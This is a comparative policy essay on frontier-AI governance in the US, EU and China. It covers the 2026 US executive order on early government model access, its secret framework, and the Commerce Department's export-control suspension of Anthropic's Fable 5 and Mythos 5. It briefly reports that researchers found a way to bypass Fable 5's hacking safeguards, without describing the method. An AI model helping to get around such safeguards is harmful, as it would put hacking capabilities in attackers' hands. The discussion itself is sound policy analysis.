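# Governing frontier AI in the United States, the European Union and China: conditional access, risk-based law and Party-led oversight compared

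## What the three regimes are and why they are compared

The United States, the European Union and China govern the most capable artificial intelligence models differently. The US government asks developers for early access to certain models on national-security grounds and has restricted who may use one of them. EU law sets duties according to the risk a model poses. China requires an assessment and registration before companies may offer certain AI services to the public, and the Communist Party directs the regulators. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models and Europe is a large market for them, so a developer that sells abroad may have to deal with more than one of these systems. As of early December 2026, all three are still changing.

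### Frontier models and the ways they reach users

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. The wording follows the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), voluntary pledges by sixteen organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu. Because the definition is relative, a model that was at the frontier in 2024 no longer is.

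Officials need something they can measure, and they have made different choices. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ computing operations used in training, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024). California's threshold is 10²⁶, according to *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a study from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE). The US federal government looks at what a model can do in cyber operations, under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The same model can therefore meet one of these definitions but not another.

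Developers deploy frontier models in roughly four ways: internal use, a limited preview, a hosted service and open weights. Each leaves a government with different means of control.

Internal use means that only the developer's own staff and software run the model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, write that companies often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for internal use, and may let internal systems write code or launch training runs. No customers complain and no outside researchers probe the model, so a government knows mostly what the company chooses to tell it. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site. Without such inspections, governments rely on reporting duties, and the existing ones are loose. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*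 (2026) points out that the EU's code of practice calls for a description of how a developer uses its model but doesn't specify what to disclose about internal deployments.

In a limited preview, the developer gives a small group of outside organisations access to a model. Because the developer knows every organisation in the group, a government can bargain over who is included. It can ask to get access first, propose members or object to some.

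A hosted service gives the public or paying customers access to a model while its weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model) stay on servers the developer controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the developer can still do: monitor usage, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. A government with legal power over the company can press it to take any of these steps, after release as well as before. This is probably the easiest kind of public release to control for the state where the developer is based. A foreign government can fine the company or block the service, but it cannot order changes on servers it has no power over.

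With open weights, the developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download and run, and none of the controls on that list works on a downloaded copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, stresses that a company can open a closed model later but nobody can reverse an open release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats such releases as irreversible. A fix reaches users only if they choose to install it. A government can act before publication, or it can regulate domestic businesses that build services on the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that official bodies regard restricting open-weight releases as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear mechanism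 for deciding when to use it.

Tse and colleagues observe that even when weights are open, running and modifying the largest models takes substantial computing power and skill, which concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors. Open weights also let regulators in any country test a model without asking the developer's permission.

A restriction on one company's hosted model is effective only until someone else publishes an equivalent. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites mid-2026 assessments that put leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights. If the gap holds, an American restriction allows months to prepare before an equivalent is published, after which no government can recall the capability.

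### Mythos and the turn to cyber capability

On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, where automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also chained together several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine.

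Attackers could use the same skill, so Anthropic gave the model to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was to let them find and patch flaws first. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) called this limited release a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models. Anthropic was also discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. By October it had moved to three tiers of access, for which security professionals could apply.

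On 2 June, eight weeks after the announcement, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme of early government access. The order does not mention Mythos, but its threshold is cyber capability, and people who followed the policy closely readily connect the two. SiliconANGLE (2026) used Mythos to explain what sort of model the order was about. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, quotes an acquaintance in national security as saying, "No one cared about AI until Mythos."

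The Mythos announcement gave the US government a reason to intervene before AI models are released. China and the EU had already claimed the right to do so on other grounds. China issued its rules on generative AI in July 2023, and the EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, so neither regime was a response to Mythos.

### Purpose, legal form and supervisor

Conditional access is a name for the US government's practice of influencing, on national-security grounds, when a model is released and to whom. The aim is to let federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their systems before attackers have equivalent tools, without slowing the industry. Congress has passed no law for this purpose. The practice rests on the June order, which expressly rules out mandatory licensing, on the Commerce Department's export controls and on what companies agree to. Several agencies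 share supervision. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", while the Commerce Department decides on export licences, which companies need to supply controlled technology to foreign persons.

The EU's AI Act is binding law intended both to create a single European market with common product-safety rules and to protect fundamental rights. Providers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's category for models that can perform many different tasks, must provide documentation and respect copyright. They have further obligations if a model carries "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. Providers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, is the main supervisor for these models, while national authorities share the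 enforcement of the rest of the Act.

China's leadership wants the country to lead the world in AI by 2030 and to spread the technology throughout the economy, while keeping control over what citizens read and say online. Most of the AI-specific rules are administrative measures on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. Regulators issued them between 2021 and 2023 to supplement general laws on cybersecurity and privacy. In January 2026, an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law brought AI into national legislation for the first time. The main supervisor is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is both a state regulator and the office of a Communist Party commission. Certain services need a security assessment and registration before the public may use them.

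### Bradford's typology and where it has aged

Many comparisons of the three start from *Digital Empires*, a 2023 book by Columbia Law School professor Anu Bradford. It distinguished a market-driven American model, a rights-driven European one and a state-driven Chinese one. In Hendrix's interview with her, *Digital Empires* (2023), Bradford traced the labels to different ideas of how markets, the state and the individual relate. In her account, Americans put free markets, free speech and the incentive to innovate first. The Chinese government also wanted technological power, but used technology for surveillance, censorship and propaganda to secure the Party's rule. Europeans found the Chinese model too oppressive and the American one too permissive, and wrote rules to check corporate power.

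Of the three labels, the American one has become the least accurate. In a January 2026 brief for the research institute Data & Society, Chen (2026) described the federal government as reducing the risk of building data centres, opening foreign markets for American AI infrastructure and buying stakes in key suppliers. CERRE reads the AI Action Plan of July 2025 as a claim to influence over everything from energy and chips to models, and concludes that US federal policy has moved closer to China's. Bradford partly agrees. In her 2025 reply to reviewers of *Digital Empires*, she recalls having already noted that the US was "increasingly playing Beijing's game" with export controls.

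In mid-2026, government involvement extended beyond industry and trade to the decision to release a model. Rinehart describes an "ad hoc licensing regime" in which companies remain nominally free to release their models, but that freedom increasingly depends on meeting standards that officials devise in secret. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, points to the administration's restrictions on two Anthropic models and to OpenAI's acceptance of a government-supervised rollout for GPT-5.6. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* describes "a few head-spinning weeks" in which the administration went from opposing any AI regulation to reviewing leading models. In a market-driven regime, the developer decides when its product is ready and customers decide whether to buy it, but the government now has a say in both decisions for the strongest American models.

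In *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, Xiaotong Sun of the University of Turku still considers the label "market-driven" valid at federal level, because Congress has enacted no comprehensive AI law. Sun's survey ends in early 2026, before the June order, but Congress had still passed no such law in October, when AFP compared the three systems in an article that eNCA carried as *US, China, EU* (2026). However, the lack of a statute is weak evidence that the government is uninvolved when officials can act through executive orders and export controls. "Market-driven" is still a fair description for the many American models below the frontier. "State-driven" would overstate the government's control, since the June scheme is voluntary on paper and, as Bradford told Hendrix, American technology companies have a record of fighting government demands in court.

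The labels "conditional access", "risk-based law" and "Party-led oversight" are also simplifications. California and New York have binding laws for frontier developers, even where federal measures are voluntary. The EU's AI Act excludes national security and defence, as Chun and colleagues note, so it cannot be used to give European intelligence services the early access to models that the American order provides for. Chinese guidance grades risk much as European law does. According to Sun, a trial guideline on ethics review issued by ten Chinese departments in April 2026 requires expert review of high-risk work, including systems that can sway public opinion and those that make autonomous decisions where safety is at stake.

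### Six tests for comparing them

*Legal basis* covers the instrument that binds a developer and the consequences of refusing to comply. Prabhakar and colleagues record a text's legal force separately from its level of detail, because a thorough voluntary guideline can address the same problem as a statute but carry no penalty. *Supervisor* covers which body decides in practice, whom it answers to, and whether it has the staff it needs.

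*Speed* covers two things: how long a developer waits between finishing a model and releasing it, and how long a government takes to respond to a new danger. The US government issued an executive order eight weeks after the Mythos announcement, while the AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force. The two kinds of speed can differ, since a government that responds quickly may still delay a particular release, and rules that took years to write may not delay any releases.

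*Predictability* is a developer's ability to tell in advance whether a rule covers its model, what evidence the supervisor will accept and when the supervisor will answer. A published computing threshold is much more predictable than a classified benchmark, even if the benchmark is a better measure of the danger.

*Effect on innovation* covers both the invention of new models and their spread through the economy. CERRE rightly separates the two, since a rule may hinder one without affecting the other. The causes of strong or weak innovation are hard to establish. Bradford attributes Europe's weak technology sector to fragmented markets, scarce venture capital, punitive bankruptcy laws and a failure to attract foreign talent. If she is right, the number of European AI companies is poor evidence of the AI Act's effect.

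*Ease of adoption elsewhere* depends on what another country would need to run the same system. CERRE points out that most leading developers are outside the jurisdiction of Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore. A country has little power to demand early access when the developer can choose not to operate there.

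## United States: early government access to models before release

When President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, American officials were already testing unreleased AI models under voluntary agreements between developers and a small civilian office in the Commerce Department. Participation is still voluntary under the order, but it gives the NSA the leading role, makes the tests secret and lets officials help choose which organisations get a model first.

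### Testing agreements before the order

The civilian office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving NIST access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not cover other frontier developers. In May 2026, Google, xAI and Microsoft signed deals for testing before deployment. Axios reported that the deals with Anthropic and OpenAI would continue.

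Five large American developers had agreed to early testing before the executive order existed. According to the law firm WilmerHale, the order adds a layer of classified evaluation by national-security agencies (*New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*). CAISI had been publishing reports on some of the models it assessed, but days after the order was signed, the administration reportedly told it to stop (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

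### From 90 days to 30

The White House came under pressure from both sides in May. More than 60 people close to Trump, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, wanted a mandatory review of the most powerful models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026). The administration was preparing a milder, voluntary scheme. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates White House cybersecurity policy, briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Reflection AI and other companies on it on 19 May, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). The draft called for disclosing models to the government 90 days before release and involving banks and other infrastructure providers early, as The Next Web reported in *Trump to sign an AI oversight order this week*.

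Trump called off the signing hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). Technology executives had reportedly pushed back, and EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports the industry's argument that 90 days would slow product releases. The signed version allows up to 30 days. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the cut "a game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying their models.

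Sacks is right only if the government's 30 days overlap with work the developer would be doing anyway. A month would fit easily into the final testing of a large model. But in August, officials reportedly encouraged companies to hand over models as close to public release as possible, when developers have less work left to do while they wait.

### The order as a developer meets it

Section 3 of the order, which the Federal Register prints in full, begins with talks in which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't name a single office to approach.

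Whether a model is designated depends on a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials share the results with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its model scored or what score would have triggered designation. The order requires officials to measure only cyber capability, so a model that was unusually good at helping to design a pathogen but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the definition.

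The director of the NSA then makes the designation, after consulting several White House and security officials. The order provides no appeal. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that this part of the scheme isn't voluntary: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He is right, although the order attaches no duty to the label. The NSA also needs access to a model to test it thoroughly, so a developer that declines the program can probably avoid designation until launch, when the agency could test the product as any customer might.

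If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property and guard against insider leaks. The order has no provision for cases where officials still have concerns when the period ends. WilmerHale reads it as giving officials no veto and leaving the release date to the developer. De Mooy thinks this is less settled in practice, because the rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 showed that nobody had defined when the 30 days begin or what justifies an extension.

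Next, the developer and the government together select "trusted partners", organisations that may use the model before the general public. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Under another part of the order, officials should help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

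In a lawsuit in October, the government produced a list of withheld records that offers some evidence of how officials select partners. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes 28 of the records as messages telling AI developers which partners officials had cleared for early access to a covered model. The government says it withheld them because the names come from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. Developers seem to submit lists of customers and then hear which ones they may give access to. The earliest message dates from 25 June, five weeks before officials finished the written framework for this process. By early August roughly 100 organisations had access, according to De Mooy, and the government had published no criteria for granting it.

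Wider release is the last step. The order sets no conditions for it and doesn't limit how long trusted partners may have exclusive use of the model beforehand. Under the order's text, the 30-day period ends when the developer gives the model to those partners, although Breaking Defense and others describe it as ending at publication. A developer that follows every step could therefore wait 30 days plus however long the partner stage takes. EDUCAUSE describes the draft's 90 days as running to public release, so the reduction from 90 days to 30 may be smaller than it appears.

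### Who does what

Three departments share the job of building the benchmark and the framework: the Treasury, the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) through the NSA, and Homeland Security through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The White House and NIST advise them.

| Body | Part in the scheme |
|---|---|
| NSA | Works on the benchmark and framework; its director designates covered frontier models |
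| Treasury | Works on the benchmark and framework; leads a clearinghouse for software flaws |
| CISA | Works on the benchmark and framework; advises on designations; directs the cyber defence of civilian agencies |
| NIST | Advises on the benchmark and framework; its centre, CAISI, has separate testing agreements |
| National Cyber Director | Advises on designations; briefs companies and handles lists of trusted partners |
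| President's science and technology assistant | Advises on the framework and on designations |

The order set a deadline of 2 July for forming GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that brings together AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm them and decide which patches to release first. Axios reported in May that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted banks involved in whatever the administration decided, which helps explain the Treasury's prominence. The clearinghouse's funding is unclear. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury made no specific request for it in the 2027 budget.

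It is harder to explain why NIST only advises under the order, since it had the agreements with developers and the experience of testing unreleased models. The text doesn't mention CAISI at all. A critic quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) wanted the work done in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing the security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to national-security staff, so agencies that judge how dangerous a model is may also be waiting to use it.

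### The legal basis

Trump issued the order under the general authority that the Constitution and federal law give the president. He cited no statute that lets an agency demand a model from its developer. Agencies must use their existing powers and budgets, which are enough to invite companies to take part and to test the models they provide. De Mooy explains that an executive order can create mandatory rules only by enforcing powers that Congress has already granted. One possible source of such powers is the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation. President Biden used it in his October 2023 order on AI to make developers report on large training runs. Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, and his own doesn't invoke the act.

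Section 3 of the order disclaims mandatory licensing and any "preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House went further on social media and denied conducting "AI model oversight" at all, according to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* by Daily, Halse and colleagues.

The disclaimer prevents an agency from citing section 3 as its authority for a licensing scheme, but the agency keeps whatever powers it has under other laws. The export-control order against Anthropic's models that summer relied on one of those powers. Another clause, standard in executive orders, states that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A developer would therefore need a contract or some other law to sue if officials kept a model for 40 days or let its details leak.

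In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the non-profit Protect Democracy argues that the government set up the process without "legal authority of any kind". A president needs no statute to ask companies for cooperation, so this objection is serious only if companies can't realistically refuse. De Mooy suspects that developers have complied because resisting would be worse for them, and WilmerHale expects that parts of the scheme may appear in government procurement standards and contracts. A company that sells to federal agencies would then have a commercial reason to take part, whatever the order says about licensing.

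The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if a major developer declines to join, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the danger. It raises the alternative of requiring tests by law. One bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would add transparency rules and security testing.

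### The framework nobody has published

The order gave officials 60 days to write the framework that would turn these outlines into procedures. On 3 August a White House official said they had met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The three companies did not see the details of the final version until a staff-level meeting at the White House on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

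Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia were among the companies represented at the meetings. The White House planned to share details only with companies in the process, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). That plan left out smaller developers, researchers and allied governments, and it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner.

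Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from people briefed that day, whose accounts appear in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They described a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but said the framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". Many companies with less advanced systems would probably not be covered. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Various officials would take part, with no single office in charge.

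This definition differs somewhat from the order's, which covers any model above a threshold of cyber capability, open or closed. "National security risks" could extend well beyond hacking, but the exclusion of open models is the larger difference. Nobody can recall an open model once it is published, so a review beforehand would be the government's only chance to act. The exclusion does have a practical reason, since giving hospitals and banks a head start makes most sense when the developer can control who gets the model next. Officials seem to have seen the problem. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, they told companies at the same meeting that they were considering an extension to open-weight models.

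The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and observers had expected the framework to be made public. Asked about this, the White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On 9 September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework.

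Protect Democracy had already requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and filed its *Complaint* (2026) in court on 1 September. The government released 132 pages within two weeks, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the result as "very partly" revealing. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the identities of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the arrangement.

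On 30 October the government refused the request in full. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the letter, it withheld all 30 records, totalling 60 pages, including a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information also reports the refusal in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. For the legal authority, the government pointed to a draft of the executive order from 24 May, which it withheld as privileged advice. It withheld the framework partly on national-security grounds, saying disclosure could cause "grave damage". This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which treated the document as unclassified, though officials may have classified some or all of it afterwards. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal, and the government is not known to have released the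 text since.

### What to classify and what to publish

*White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that the White House didn't respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private. It is still easy to argue for classifying the tests. A good benchmark for hacking ability contains realistic attack problems, and publishing them would show foreign intelligence services what the NSA worries about. Developers could also train their models on the problems, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would then mean little. De Mooy, one of the scheme's more detailed critics, accepts that some of the technical detail should stay classified. Withholding the partners' names may also be justified, since a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool would interest anyone hoping to steal it.

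None of this justifies keeping the rules secret. De Mooy's model is export control, where for decades the government kept its assessment methods secret but published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies could work out whether a rule applied to them. For AI, she proposes that the government publish the categories of capability that trigger a review and the standard of evidence, and set a maximum period after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power. She also wants written reasons, a right of appeal and yearly statistics on how many models officials reviewed and with what outcome. An adversary would learn little from any of these measures.

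Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, made a similar request in August. Their letter, which Sen. Schiff's office (2026) released, asked the administration to explain its standards in an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary.

The two cases conflict mainly over the threshold. If the NSA published the level of cyber capability that triggers designation, a developer could aim just below it. Software makers did something similar with encryption when they shipped deliberately weakened products for export. But a company that limits its model's hacking ability to stay below the threshold has arguably done what the government wanted. The greater risk is that a model looks safe during review and becomes more capable through later training, and keeping the threshold secret doesn't prevent that either.

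Secrecy also works against the scheme's purpose. A voluntary review protects hospitals and banks only if developers sign up, and Semafor reports concern in the industry that firms outside the briefings won't, because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that mostly the largest companies have read the rules, while developers of open models were largely left out of the preview. On balance, the case for publishing the criteria is much stronger than the case against, and the tests themselves would remain secret.

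### The September accord and the state laws

AI companies made their own commitments to audits and board oversight in an accord of 29 September 2026. These measures could cover risks that a government test of hacking ability would miss. The accord carries no penalties, so a company that ignored an auditor's findings would risk its reputation but not a fine.

Binding duties for frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law requires developers to hand over a model before release. The Trump administration has been trying to replace state AI laws with a single national policy,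 first through an executive order in December 2025 and then through recommendations to Congress on 20 March 2026. Kaletka (2026) notes in *The Trump AI National Policy Framework* that federal regulators and private lawsuits could still hold companies to account if the state laws fell. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a bipartisan discussion draft released around the time of the June order would temporarily suspend certain state AI laws. The Justice Department has also joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. A federal win could encourage similar challenges to the California and New York laws, even though the Colorado law doesn't deal with frontier safety.

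## United States: restricting who may use a model

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order ruling out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department, relying on export-control law, told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models. Anthropic switched both off worldwide. Two weeks after that, the administration limited the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 simply by asking. By then, the Pentagon was using procurement law to remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

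### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing for defensive work. The public launch was a reversal for Anthropic, which less than three months earlier had thought no existing safeguards were good enough, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

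According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total helping to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. After the launch, American officials learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reported a way to bypass the safeguards.

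The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to apply for an individual licence before supplying either model to any other country or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The restriction applied to foreign citizens working for Anthropic in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account of the letter, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal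 and civil penalties. The law firm HSF Kramer writes that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what the factual basis for the order was, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and who could decide to restore access. On 23 June an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government.

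Lutnick partly relented on Friday 26 June, though Fable 5 remained unavailable. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 American organisations, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

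On 30 June a third letter lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by lawyers who represented Legion, lists three commitments that Lutnick's letter set as conditions: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The department may reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if "circumstances change".

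Anthropic also announced that it would give the government wider early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, set aside computing power for official testing, and join the vulnerability clearinghouse created by the June executive order. The order invites developers to do much of this voluntarily. Anthropic had already had testing agreements for nearly two years and might have made these promises anyway, but it made them while its best public model was switched off.

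### Whether the danger justified the order

Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in the Amazon report and found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. Spencer Fane reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

Whether that defence succeeds depends on what export controls are meant to prevent. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests. Officials applying an incremental-risk test ask whether a model lets an adversary do something that other available tools don't. Officials applying a capability-based test ask only whether the model has a dangerous ability, even if other tools have it too. Hoefer thinks critics dismiss the capability-based test too easily, because a government that waits for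 proof that an ability is new may act only after the ability has spread.

On the incremental test, the order looks hard to justify because an American export control does not restrict Kimi. The better argument for it is that a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards could have been the first sign of a larger one. Only those safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which Anthropic said was better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic replies that nobody had found a method that unlocked a broad range of hacking abilities, although it expects that someone eventually will.

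The government hasn't published its own assessment. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive, as S&P Global (2026) reported. When members asked whether his bureau had done an analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, the department's testing office. But Anthropic reports that CAISI examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The two accounts leave the reason for the order unclear, though they don't strictly contradict each other, because safeguards can be stronger than anyone else's and still not strong enough for a model like Mythos.

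Officials may also have worried about China gaining access to Mythos. Semafor reported American concern that a Mythos partner, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too closely linked to China. Hoefer mentions a single-sourced report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic says officials never raised this with the company. Such a worry would explain why officials restricted Mythos, but not why they also restricted the heavily safeguarded public model.

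### How one letter could impose a licence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. Exporters usually check their products against a published list of controlled items. A Biden administration rule added the weights of some AI models to the list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and has not enforced it.

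BIS can bypass the list by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies it that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes such letters as fairly routine in the chip trade, where they usually concern particular customers in China and often come before a public rule. The Anthropic letter was unusual because it applied to every foreigner in the world.

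Lutnick cited two legal provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that a model with strong hacking abilities could pose this risk. But it finds no precedent for using a country-specific rule to impose a worldwide licence requirement, which also covered civilians in countries such as Canada.

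The other provision, a section of the Act, allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. In their June letter, the four House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the section requires. Kessler later told the House committee that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter doesn't need one. That may be right for the regulation on military intelligence, but it is less convincing for the interim controls because the Act itself requires that process.

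The order could apply inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. For example, a chip designer in California who shows a controlled blueprint to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa has legally exported it to India. US permanent residents are not foreign persons under the rule.

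### Whether using a hosted model is an export

A deemed export requires a "release" of technology. Someone using Fable 5 types a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release of the model.

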